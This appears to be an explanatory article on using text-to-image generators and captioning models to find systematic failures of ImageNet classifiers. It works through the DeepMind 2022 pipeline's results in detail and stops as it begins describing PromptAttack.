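# Finding Failures in Vision Models with Image Generators and Captioning Models

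## Why average accuracy hides failures, and the tools used to find them

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test photographs that it names correctly. A classifier with a high average can still fail repeatedly on one kind of picture, such as flies photographed on flowers, and the average does not show this. Since 2022 several research groups have searched for such failures with image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, and captioning models, which turn a picture into a written description. Both kinds of model already existed for other purposes. The "tested model" is the one whose failures the researchers want to find.

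### What a classifier outputs

For each picture, a classifier outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the probabilities that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gave for an ordinary photograph of a cat. They were 71.1% for "tabby cat", 17.3% for "grey fox" and 3.3% for "Siamese cat", with the remaining 8.3% spread over all the other classes.

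Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the right class has the highest probability. Top-3 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among the three most probable. If the cat were a Siamese, the output above would be wrong under the top-1 rule but correct under the top-3 rule. Failing the top-3 rule is more serious than failing only the top-1 rule, because at least three wrong classes ranked above the right one.

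The list of classes most often comes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Most researchers use the name to mean the subset used in an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Since 2012 this subset has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (testing during development, 50 per class) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers entered each class name and its synonyms into image search engines, in English and in translation, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the class. The organisers checked 1,500 of the test images themselves and found five wrong labels.

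Two features of ImageNet make error counts harder to interpret. Some classes are very similar (120 of them are dog breeds), so a classifier may make mistakes that most people would make too. Each photograph also has only one label, even if it shows several things. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a classifier that answers "apple" is marked wrong despite naming something in the picture. The ImageNet competition dealt with this by allowing five guesses per picture, and top-3 accuracy is a stricter measure that allows three.

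### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 photographs of minivans, and 200 of them show a minivan in a snowy forest. The tested model gets 100 of those 200 wrong, along with 400 of the other 9,800. That makes 500 mistakes in 10,000, so the model is 95% accurate, and on minivans in snowy forests it is no better than a coin toss. If a subgroup (a set of images that share some describable property) makes up a share *s* of the test set, then

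overall accuracy = *s* × accuracy on the subgroup + (1 − *s*) × accuracy on the rest.

When *s* is 0.02, even total failure on the subgroup lowers average accuracy by at most two percentage points. But if the same model is used where 40% of minivans are in snowy forests, *s* rises to 0.4 and accuracy drops to about 78%. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, give this as a reason to test rare subgroups before relying on a model for applications such as automated driving.

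ImageNet's validation set has too few photographs to measure a model's failure rate on small subgroups, meaning the share of a subgroup's images that the model gets wrong. Each class has 50 photographs, so a subgroup that makes up 2% of its class has one on average, and there is a better than one-in-three chance that it has none. With a single photograph, the measured failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. With a hundred, if the true rate were 50%, the measured rate would land within about ten points of it 95% of the time, but those photographs would have to be found or made.

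Metzen and colleagues call a subgroup a systematic error when the model is likely to misclassify its members and a large share of those members have something in common that a person can recognise. A set of unrelated mistakes doesn't qualify, however large it is. Their formal definition also subtracts any error that no classifier could avoid, since some pictures are too ambiguous for anyone to classify.

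How high the probability has to be is a matter of convention, but it is natural to compare it with the model's failure rate on the whole class. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple measure called the error ratio, which is the error rate on images with a given property divided by the model's overall error rate. A ratio of 1 means that the property makes no difference. The minivans in snowy forests have a ratio of 10, because 50% is ten times 5%.

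### Spurious correlations and adversarial examples

Systematic errors often come from spurious correlations, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but doesn't define it. A stock example, repeated by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, is the cow on green pasture. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a model can score well by answering "cow" whenever it detects pasture. Ordinary training does not prevent this. As Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal*, any correlation that also holds in the test data improves the score, and test photographs from the same sources as the training photographs have the same grass in them. Exposing the shortcut requires images that break the correlation, such as a cow on a beach.

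A high failure rate on one kind of image and reliance on a spurious correlation are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A model might fail on minivans in snowy forests because snow mostly appeared with snowplows in its training data, which would be a spurious correlation. Or it might fail because the training data contained hardly any minivans half-covered in snow. The failure rate could be the same in both cases, so a high rate does not by itself establish the cause. Conversely, a model that relies heavily on grass to recognize cows can make no mistakes as long as the cows in its test images are on grass.

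Adversarial examples are a different matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe an adversarial image as a clean image plus a small distortion that someone has crafted to confuse a classifier. They write the corresponding kind of robustness as a worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

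Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and δ the change to the pixels. The budget *b* limits the size of the change, and researchers usually set it so low that a person would hardly notice. An attacker computes δ to target a particular model, and nobody can say in words what the altered images have in common. A systematic error occurs on images that haven't been altered in this way, and a short phrase can describe it. People therefore look for systematic errors by searching through descriptions rather than pixel changes.

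Researchers' terms do not always follow this distinction. The "natural adversarial examples" in the title of Hendrycks and Zhao's paper are unaltered photographs that classifiers mislabel, and PromptAttack, a method from Metzen and colleagues, searches through written prompts.

### Generators, captioners and CLIP

The generators in this line of work are mostly text-to-image diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, anything from a light grain to complete static, and the network estimates the added noise from the noisy picture and the caption. After extensive training, the network can generate a picture from pure static and a written prompt. It estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of the estimate, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times, until the picture fits the prompt. Stable Diffusion,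 a model that anyone can download, does all this on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result into pixels at the end.

Because the starting static is random, the same prompt yields a different picture every time. "A photo of a minivan" doesn't specify the weather, the paint or the camera angle, so the generator fills these in, roughly following the patterns in its training pictures. "A photo of a minivan in a snowy forest" fixes the surroundings and lets the rest vary. A researcher can therefore generate a hundred pictures of a subgroup that might appear only once in a photograph collection. Most generators have a setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Raising it makes the pictures match the words more closely but also resemble each other more.

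The serious weakness is that the generated picture may not match the prompt. Such a picture is called an invalid image. For example, if the prompt is for a ladle but the generator produces an ordinary spoon, a tested model that answers "spoon" is right, but a search that takes the label from the prompt will count the answer as a failure.

A captioner does the reverse of an image generator and turns a picture into text. It converts the picture into lists of numbers, from which a language model produces a sentence word by word. It is trained on pictures with captions that people wrote. To search for failures, one can caption the misclassified pictures and count the words in the captions. If "flower" occurs in most captions of misclassified flies but in few captions of correctly classified flies, flowers are a candidate explanation for the errors. However, the captioner has no information about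 why the tested model failed, and it may leave out the property that caused an error if captions don't usually mention it.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a picture and a text match. It has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each converts its input into a list of numbers of the same length, which can be thought of as an arrow. OpenAI trained the networks together on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web with their accompanying text, so that the arrows for a picture and its own text point in similar directions and the arrows for mismatched pairs do not. The score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice even a good match scores far below 1, so researchers mostly use the score to compare and rank pairs.

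CLIP can also classify images without any further training. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual method, which compares the picture with "A photo of a [category]" for every category and picks the category with the highest score. CLIP is therefore sometimes the model being tested and sometimes a tool for testing other models. The second role calls for some caution. Suppose a researcher discards every generated picture of a minivan that CLIP scores as a poor match for the word "minivan". If CLIP has the same difficulty with snow as the tested model, the filter will discard the valid pictures that would have revealed the problem.

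Researchers call all these models "off-the-shelf" when they use them as released, without retraining. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, downloaded the published version of Stable Diffusion and wrote prompts for it. Skipping retraining reduces the computation a search needs and lets researchers replace an older generator with a better one, but any mistakes the tools make carry over into the search.

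### The hand-built benchmarks

Long before they had usable image generators, researchers tested for particular weaknesses with hand-built benchmarks, which are fixed test sets that people designed, collected or altered for the purpose. Several are still used. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

Some of the benchmarks consist of altered ImageNet pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C with programs that apply 15 types of corruption, including motion blur, fog, snow and the artefacts of heavy compression, to the validation photographs at five levels of severity. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, leaving the outlines of the objects roughly in place. For ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes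 such as dog, insect and vehicle, Xiao and colleagues separated the objects from their backgrounds and made seven altered versions of each picture. In some versions the object is blacked out, and in others it is pasted onto the background of another picture from the same class or a different one.

Other benchmarks use newly collected pictures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues made ImageNet-A by downloading photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from the web, deleting those that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, and selecting clear pictures by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, they kept 80. ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes. The pictures came mainly from Flickr, through searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and paid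 workers and then graduate students removed the wrong ones.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) required the most labour. 5,982 paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions on a phone screen that randomly set the room, camera angle and object rotation. They took 95,824 photographs at roughly a minute and a half each, or about 2,400 hours in total. Checking removed about half, and the remaining 50,000 cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

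ImageNet-X adds annotations to existing ImageNet photographs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had annotators compare each of the 50,000 validation photographs with three typical photographs of the same class, mark which of 16 factors (such as pose, background, lighting and partial occlusion) set it apart, and describe the difference in a few words.

Labour is only one of the problems. Zhang and colleagues object that a benchmark of web photographs can contain only what someone has already photographed and put online. Metzen and colleagues add that the number of images needed grows exponentially when conditions interact, as when a model can handle snow or forests but not both together. A set of hard pictures may also not show why they are hard. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues started from this complaint about ImageNet-A, which shows that a model fails on a photograph but not whether the pose or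 the lighting was to blame.

Searches that use generators and captioners try to get around these limits, and they differ a good deal in how much human work they keep. They vary in where the candidate images come from, who decides the right answer, and who or what describes the failure. A generator may create the images from scratch, a program may edit real photographs, or a person may search an existing collection. Graduate students decided the right answers for ImageNet-A, whereas a prompt supplies a label automatically, but that label may be wrong for the image. A person or another system has to describe the failure in words, because the tested model outputs only a list of probabilities.

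## Generating, captioning and regenerating: the DeepMind pipeline of 2022

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined an image generator and a captioner to search for failures. The generator makes pictures of a class until the tested model gets some wrong. The captioner describes those pictures, and the generator makes a new batch from each description. If the model fails on the new batch far more often than on ordinary pictures of the class, the researchers have found a weakness, and the caption describes it. They mainly tested a publicly available ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and call it a proof of concept.

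### The condition a caption has to meet

The search looks for a caption *z* that satisfies

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) \gg P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big)$$

where *y* is the right class, *x* a picture and *f*(*x*) the tested model's answer. The left side is the failure rate on pictures of the class that also fit the caption, and the right side is the failure rate on pictures of the class in general. If *y* is "fly" and *z* is "it is on a flower", the model has to fail much more often on flies on flowers than on flies. The sign ≫ means "much greater than" and sets no exact threshold.

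A second version concerns one particular wrong answer, the target label, written ȳ:

$$P\big(f(x)=\bar{y} \mid z, y\big) \gg P\big(f(x)=\bar{y} \mid y\big)$$

A caption can satisfy this version while barely changing the overall failure rate. For example, if a model almost never calls a fly a bee, a caption can make that mistake a hundred times more common and the overall rate will stay about the same.

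Nobody can sample randomly from all possible pictures of flies, so the pipeline samples from an image generator instead. It likewise uses a captioner to approximate the range of descriptions that would fit a picture. Every rate in the main experiments is therefore measured on generated pictures, and a separate check is needed to see whether it holds for photographs.

### From a plain prompt to a tested caption

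The generator was Imagen, which Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, had introduced a few months earlier. A language model converts the prompt into numbers, a diffusion model turns those into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two further diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt *c* and once without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

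$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon(x_t, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the half-finished picture and *w* is the guidance weight. At *w* = 1 the program uses the prompted estimate alone, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Saharia and colleagues found that a high weight can make pictures garish and unnatural. Wiles and colleagues lowered the weight by a sixth to get more varied pictures, because the search can only find conditions that happen to appear in pictures from the plain prompt.

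The baseline prompt has the form "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The word in brackets steers the generator away from other meanings of "fly". It comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from the general to the specific. The words "realistic photograph" are meant to discourage drawings and paintings.

Only gross errors count as failures. The tested model fails on a picture if its three most probable classes include neither the right class nor any class with the same parent in the WordNet tree. For crayfish, Wiles and colleagues also accepted spiny lobster, American lobster, Dungeness crab and king crab. "Bee" is still an error for a fly, because WordNet puts the two in different orders of insect. The rule excludes confusions between similar classes, which make ImageNet error counts hard to interpret. It also makes the baseline failure rate very small,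 so dividing by it produces very large ratios.

An optional next step groups the failures so that the captioner has fewer cases to explain. The program first separates them by the model's wrong answer. Within each wrong answer, it links any two pictures whose features, computed by another pretrained network, have a cosine similarity above 0.85. Pictures connected by a chain of these links form one group. Bad grouping can hide a failure, because the caption of a mixed group may not describe any particular kind of failure, but it cannot create a false one, because the program later measures the failure rate of every caption.

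The captioner was the nine-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, another DeepMind model. Wiles and colleagues gave it three pictures from the web (two penguins, a portrait of a famous person, and three kittens under a blanket) with descriptions that a person had written in short sentences. Flamingo then captioned each failure in the same style, starting from the words of the baseline prompt so that the caption was guaranteed to contain the right class. They used the same three descriptions in every experiment, and writing them was the only expert labour the captioning required.

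The ideal caption for a group of pictures is the one from which the generator would be most likely to produce that group. Computing this for every possible caption is infeasible, so the program collects the captions of all the pictures in the group, splits them into sentences, and builds a new caption one sentence at a time. Each time, it adds the sentence that makes the caption most probable across the whole group, according to the captioner. This uses the probability of a caption given a picture in place of the probability of a picture given a caption, which is valid only if all captions are equally likely beforehand, and Wiles and colleagues concede that they are not. The shortcut should favour sentences that fit almost any photograph, such as one about a blurred background, so the next step has to remove them.

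In that step Imagen generates new pictures from the caption and the program measures the failure rate again. One caption for flies added four sentences to the baseline prompt, describing a sharp picture of a fly on a yellow flower with blurry greenery behind it. The program then tested each sentence separately with the baseline prompt and tried removing adjectives from the most promising one, which left "it is on a flower". A person can also test a rival explanation without collecting any photographs, by editing the caption and running the measurement again.

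### Flies on flowers, in numbers

With the baseline prompt, the ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of the fly pictures and answered "bee" on 0.0014%. Wiles and colleagues measured the second rate by generating pictures until the model had answered "bee" 20 times, which at that rate took about 1.4 million pictures. After they added "it is on a flower" to the prompt, 20 such errors took about 2,800 pictures, a rate of 0.72%. They reported this as a 497-fold increase.

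Stopping at a fixed number of errors gives every rate the same relative precision, however rare the error is. With 20 errors on each side, the 95% range for the ratio extends by a factor of almost two in each direction, from about 270 to 920 around the estimate of 497. The increase is certainly large, but its size is known only roughly.

The rate at which the tested model called flies bees was 497 times higher for flies on flowers, but it rose only from roughly one picture in 70,000 to about one in 140, which is below 1%. The total failure rate on flies on flowers was 4.11%, nine times the baseline, and most of those failures were wrong answers other than "bee". This is not a systematic error by the strict definition of Metzen and colleagues, which requires that the model be likely to misclassify members of the subgroup. It qualifies only under the looser comparison with the failure rate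 of the whole class.

The same model failed on 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies, a higher rate than on Imagen's pictures of flies on flowers. The difference was larger for crayfish (18% on ImageNet photographs, 0.93% on Imagen's pictures) and Persian cats (16% and 0.11%). Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen produces more typical, conservative pictures than photographers do. Failure rates from this search are useful for comparing captions, but they don't predict how often the model will fail in use.

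The 497-fold increase also limits how many baseline pictures can show flies on flowers of the same sort as those from the longer prompt. If they made up a share *s* of the baseline, they alone would contribute *s* × 0.72% to its "bee" rate. That rate is only 0.0014%, so *s* can be no more than about 0.2%, or one picture in 500. Either Imagen hardly ever puts a fly on a flower unless prompted to, or its flies on flowers look different when prompted, with a bigger blossom, say, or a more bee-like insect. In the first case, the search found the flower through a handful of chance pictures out of more than a million. In the second, part of the increase comes from the generator and not from the subgroup.

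### Crayfish and Persian cats

| Class and target label | Words added | Any failure | Target label | Increase in target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, bee | it is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 497-fold |
| Crayfish, chainlink fence | it is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 3,721-fold |
| Persian cat, snow leopard | the background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% | 14-fold |

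The crayfish result has the largest ratio and probably the simplest explanation. A net looks like a chainlink fence, and the tested model also predicted "honeycomb", "window screen" and "spider web". Wiles and colleagues interpret these errors as a failure to tell which object is the main subject of a picture. That is a milder weakness than predicting a bee where there is none, because the mesh is in the picture and ImageNet scoring cannot give credit for recognizing it.

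The classifier most often mistook Persian cats for lynxes, which accounted for 87.3% of all failures. "Snow leopard" was so rare that collecting 20 cases from the baseline prompt required generating about nine million images, seven times the number in ImageNet's training set. A green background made this error 14 times as common, but it still occurred in only one image in 31,000. Wiles and colleagues observe that the classifier predicted wild animals in general more often when the cat was outdoors, which seems to describe the weakness better than the green background the search found.

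Wiles and colleagues used 160 of Google's TPU v4 chips, spread over 20 machines, for each pair of class and target label and for each caption under test. Saharia and colleagues had trained Imagen's basic 64-by-64 model on 256 chips of the same type. Ready-made models remove the need to train a generator, but searching for a one-in-a-million error with them still takes more hardware than most laboratories have. Much of the computation was needed because Wiles and colleagues chose rare target labels. A search for failures of any kind would have needed about 4,000 baseline fly pictures to find 20.

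To test whether chance could explain the differences, Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish measurements ten times. In each run they generated pictures until ten had produced the target label, or stopped at 20,000 if none had. They switched to the top-1 rule to save time. The baseline prompts gave a rate of 0.00% for both, while the longer captions gave 0.58% for flies (standard deviation 0.15) and 2.09% for crayfish (0.56). A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranking of the runs and makes no assumption about how the rates are distributed, gave p-values of 0.00015 and 0.00006. Chance is very unlikely to explain the differences for these two pairs. However, they had the largest increases of the original three, and the test covers only Imagen's pictures and this one classifier.

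The fly result was weaker in vision transformers, classifiers that cut a picture into square patches and process the patches together. Wiles and colleagues tried two, both more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-50. The one with 32-pixel patches labelled 0.023% of the flies on flowers as bees, up 114-fold from its baseline. The one with 8-pixel patches did so for 0.0027%, or one picture in 37,000, up 13.5-fold. The bias therefore has the same direction in all three models but is almost negligible in practice in the best of them. The result is little evidence of how many weaknesses the transformers have in total, since they might fail on pictures generated from a different caption.

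### Thirty-six more pairs

Wiles and colleagues then ran the search on some of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A and listed 36 further pairs of class and target label. Here a picture counted as misclassified if the model's top prediction was wrong and did not share a WordNet parent with the right class, a looser standard than before. The increases in target failure rate range from 2-fold to 2,264-fold, with a median of about 13-fold. Nine of the 36 captions still had rates below 1%, and another nine had rates above 10%.

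This selection sets the rates on Imagen's pictures beside those on photographs from Google Image Search, which Wiles and colleagues collected as a check.

| Class and target label | Words added | Imagen pictures | Web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, hummingbird | flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| Jeep, snowplow | parked in the snow | 0.30% → 17.86% | 5.84% → 21.89% |
| Lighthouse, submarine | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
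| African chameleon, agama | holding a stick, orange and white | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighter, candle | with a flame coming out | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |
| Scorpion, crayfish | on a person's hand | 0.0042% → 0.13% | 0.21% → 0.67% |
| Feather boa, Maltese dog | white and fluffy | 4.59% → 41.67% | 0% → 0% |
| Envelope, ping-pong ball | white with a red dot | 1.04% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
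| Balloon, ping-pong ball | yellow, blurred background | 0.53% → 17.86% | 0% → 0% |
| Sea lion, killer whale | jumping out of the water | 0.14% → 4.31% | 0% → 0% |
| Capuchin, gorilla | black and white photograph | 0.011% → 0.84% | 0% → 0% |
| Bee, rock crab | flying, black background | 0.086% → 0.18% | 0% → 0% |

Several of these errors are easy to believe, such as mistaking a jeep in snow for a snowplow or a robin in flight for a hummingbird, because snowplows usually appear in snow and hummingbirds in flight. Others are less clearly the model's fault. A lighter with a flame looks a lot like a candle, so confusing the two is understandable.

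The bee and rock crab pair is the weakest. A twofold difference between two counts of 20 errors is close to what chance can produce, especially as the search had several captions to choose from. The target label is also unreliable. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists check all 13,450 of ImageNet's validation photographs of wild animals. The ecologists judged 12.3% of the labels wrong overall, and 96% of the "rock crab" labels. The same process produced the training set, so it probably has similar faults. If so, the answer "rock crab" doesn't mean that the model confused the bee with a rock crab in particular.

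### Other generators and real photographs

A peculiarity of Imagen could produce all of these results. Some of the recorded errors could come from invalid images, such as a picture of a bee generated from a prompt for a fly on a flower. Even rare mistakes of this kind could matter. In a sample of 2,000 pictures, Imagen generated something from the wrong WordNet family 1.45% of the time, twice the rate of "bee" errors for flies on flowers.

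Wiles and colleagues therefore gave the fly and crayfish captions to DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, and made 30 pictures from each. With the plain fly prompt, the ResNet-50 classified 18 pictures correctly and labelled none "bee". With the flower added, it classified 14 correctly and labelled nine "bee". With the plain crayfish prompt, it classified 29 correctly and labelled none "chainlink fence". With the net added, it classified 21 correctly and labelled four "chainlink fence". By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a split of nine to zero would occur by chance about once in 500 trials, and a split of four to zero about once in nine. So the flower effect appears in a second generator, but the evidence for the net is only suggestive.

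The model's absolute failure rate was 40% on DALL-E 2's plain pictures of flies and 0.48% on Imagen's. Wiles and colleagues suspect that DALL-E 2's pictures were lower in quality or less typical. A failure rate measured on generated pictures depends on the generator at least as much as on the caption. In May 2023, Wiles and colleagues revised the paper and added pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from the same captions.

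For photographs, they used Google Image Search, with 30 results for each of "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". Adding the flower raised the number of "bee" answers from none to two, and adding the net raised the number of "chainlink fence" answers from none to four. A rise from none to two in samples of 30 could be due to chance, so these photographs give little support to the flower effect, which is the paper's main example.

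Wiles and colleagues ran a larger check on the 36 further pairs. They downloaded the first 100 results for the plain and the longer caption of each pair and classified them with five ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting values. The target label was more frequent with the longer caption for six pairs, which are the first six rows of the table above. For the other 30, its frequency was zero with both captions.

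The failures on jeeps in snow and flying robins hold up on photographs. The jeep rate is higher on photographs, at 21.89%, than on Imagen's pictures, and the differences for both jeeps and robins are large compared with the variation among the five networks. The scorpion result is very weak. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* lists the plain rate for scorpions as 0.21% with a standard deviation of 0.46, which corresponds to one network making one mistake in just under a hundred photographs and the other four making none. The longer caption seems to have added about two mistakes.

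Even in the confirmed cases, the increases are smaller in photographs than in Imagen's pictures. A flying robin is 2,264 times as likely as robins in general to be labeled a "hummingbird" in Imagen's pictures, and 9 times as likely in photographs. For jeeps in snow, the factor drops from 59 to a little under 4. Photographs that a search engine returns for "jeep" already include some in snow and some at odd angles, so their baseline error rate is higher, which limits how large the ratio can be.

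Wiles and colleagues presume that the 30 pairs at zero had too few photographs for the failure to show up, and they list being able to generate as many pictures as necessary as an advantage of their method. This is a good explanation for a rate like 0.84%, since a hundred photographs might well contain no such error, but it cannot be right for the high rates. Of the nine captions with target failure rates above 10% on Imagen's pictures, three also produced the failure on photographs and six never did. If 41.67% of white, fluffy feather boas were really misclassified as Maltese dogs, a hundred photographs would produce about 40 such errors, but five networks made none.

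Some other difference must account for those six. Google's results may not have matched the captions, which is easy to imagine for an envelope with a red dot on it. Or Imagen's white feather boas may look more like dogs than real ones do. Nobody appears to have checked the photographs by hand in this larger test, so mismatched photographs could have hidden real failures or added false ones. For example, a search for a jeep in snow can return jeeps fitted with a plough blade, for which "snowplow" is a fair answer.

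### Looking for causes in the training photographs

A caption such as "it is on a flower" describes when the model fails but not why. To investigate causes, Wiles and colleagues took generated pictures that a vision transformer had misclassified. For each one, they retrieved the ten most similar photographs of any class from ImageNet's training set and the ten most similar of the correct class. The transformer's second-to-last layer converts each picture into a list of numbers, from which the last layer computes the answer, and they measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine similarity of their lists.

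In one failure, the transformer classified a picture of a mushroom as a snail. The picture's ten nearest neighbours were all photographs of snails that, like the mushroom picture, contained human skin and grass. The nearest mushroom pictures contained neither. The transformer also classified a cabbage butterfly as a barn spider. The ten neighbours of that picture showed spiders in front of a white web, which resembled the net in the butterfly picture. When it classified a flagpole as a ski, the ten neighbours were pictures labelled "ski", with snow on the ground and blue sky above. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the transformer associates hands with snails, nets with spiders and snow with skis.

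The conclusion is plausible, but the neighbours' labels are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The last layer computes its answer from the same numbers that define the distance, so a picture that the transformer classifies as a snail will usually lie near snails, whatever caused the error. The visual features that people can see the neighbours share are more informative, but the evidence for these is a small set of examples that people interpreted. A direct test would have been to generate the same mushroom without the hand and check whether the transformer still classified it as a snail. The caption-editing step was designed for this sort of test.

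Independent evidence shows that ImageNet contains this kind of correlation. Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the validation photographs across five classes of fish, mostly because anglers had held up their catch for the camera. In the class "leaf beetle", the surroundings had misled even whoever assigned the labels, since 52% of the labels were wrong and most of the mislabeled photographs showed other kinds of beetle sitting on leaves. A model trained on photographs like these could easily learn to use a leaf, a hand or a net to identify the animal.

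### How open-ended the search was

Wiles and colleagues call the search open-ended, meaning that it needs no prior assumption about what kind of failure to look for. This is true of the captions, since nobody specified flowers, nets or stripes on an envelope beforehand, and a person listing conditions in advance would probably not have included the stripes.

Wiles and colleagues drew the classes in the three main cases at random, but they picked the target labels "bee", "chainlink fence" and "snow leopard" by hand. "Snow leopard" is an odd choice for a search that is supposed to be guided by the failures it finds, since almost nine in ten of the failures were "lynx". The 36 further pairs come from an unspecified part of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, so readers can't tell how many searches found nothing worth listing.

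The three example captions also restrict the search, though less obviously. They mention colours, backgrounds, positions and whether the subject faces the camera. The captions the search found largely describe the same things: a flamingo "facing the camera", a bee against a black background, a white kimono. Examples that described the weather or the age of the objects might have led to different discoveries.

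The Persian cat results show that this kind of search can miss an important condition. When Wiles and colleagues wrote the caption "it is walking in the snow" themselves, the rate of "snow leopard" predictions was 0.016%, five times the rate with the green background that the search had found. The total failure rate was 8.15%, against 0.64% with the green background and 0.11% for the baseline prompt. Snow mattered more by both measures, and it is an obvious condition to test when a cat is mistaken for a snow leopard. The search missed it because the captioner can only describe conditions that appear among the baseline failures, and Imagen rarely produces a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions snow.

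Wiles and colleagues state that their method can show that failures exist but not that there are none. Their example is a lawnmower falling from the sky, which appears in a real ImageNet photograph but which a generator would almost never produce from the plain prompt. They note that the generator could be steered towards pictures that are difficult for the tested model, instead of sampling at random, but they left this out to keep the demonstration simple.

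Steering would not help where the generator is weak. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study that searches for the failures of text-to-image models, offers preliminary evidence that these failures are linked to scarce training data. A classifier is likely to be weak on the same subjects, because both kinds of model learn from images on the web. The subgroups that most need testing may therefore be the ones a generator draws worst.

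Captions also limit the search, because it can only find failures that can be described in a few short sentences. Wiles and colleagues show a crayfish that the tested model mistook for a chainlink fence. Flamingo's caption accurately described the crayfish as orange, very detailed and facing the camera, with two antennae, but this didn't help because a new picture generated from that caption might not contain whatever caused the error. Wiles and colleagues say the reason for the error is obvious to anyone who looks at the picture, but admit that they could not easily have put it into a short caption either.

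A captioner may also invent reasons for a failure. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used an image-to-text model to explain the errors of a vision system for cars, and found that the image-to-text model often predicted failure for pictures that had caused none. The DeepMind pipeline protects well against this because it accepts a caption's explanation only after the generator has produced new pictures from the caption and the tested model has failed on them. Testing an invented reason therefore wastes only computing time, but later steps cannot recover a real reason that the captioner leaves out.

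Metzen and colleagues, who published PromptAttack the following year, object to this dependence on captioning and grouping rules. They also object that an open-ended search does not guarantee coverage of the conditions that matter for a given use. An engineer approving a model for winter roads needs to know it was tested in snow, but an open-ended search includes snow only if the generator happens to produce it.

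## PromptAttack: testing combinations of conditions listed in advance

Metzen and colleagues developed PromptAttack at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and published it in 2023. Before generating any images, engineers list the conditions in which the tested model has to work, such as vehicle colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds. A program combines these into prompts, Stable Diffusion generates a batch of images from each prompt, and the program ranks the prompts by how poorly the tested model does on the images.

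They call the list an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the full range of conditions in which a system has to work. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety work on aircraft and railways also uses such domains, usually to judge whether test data are complete. In PromptAttack, the domain consists of several dimensions with a few values each, and a subgroup takes one value from every dimension. For example, five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car give 100 subgroups, such as red vans in forests.

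### From a definition of risk to a ranking

The risk of a classifier *f* on a subgroup *z* is its average loss there:

$$R_f(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y\mid z)}\; L\big(f(\cdot\mid x),\, y\big)$$

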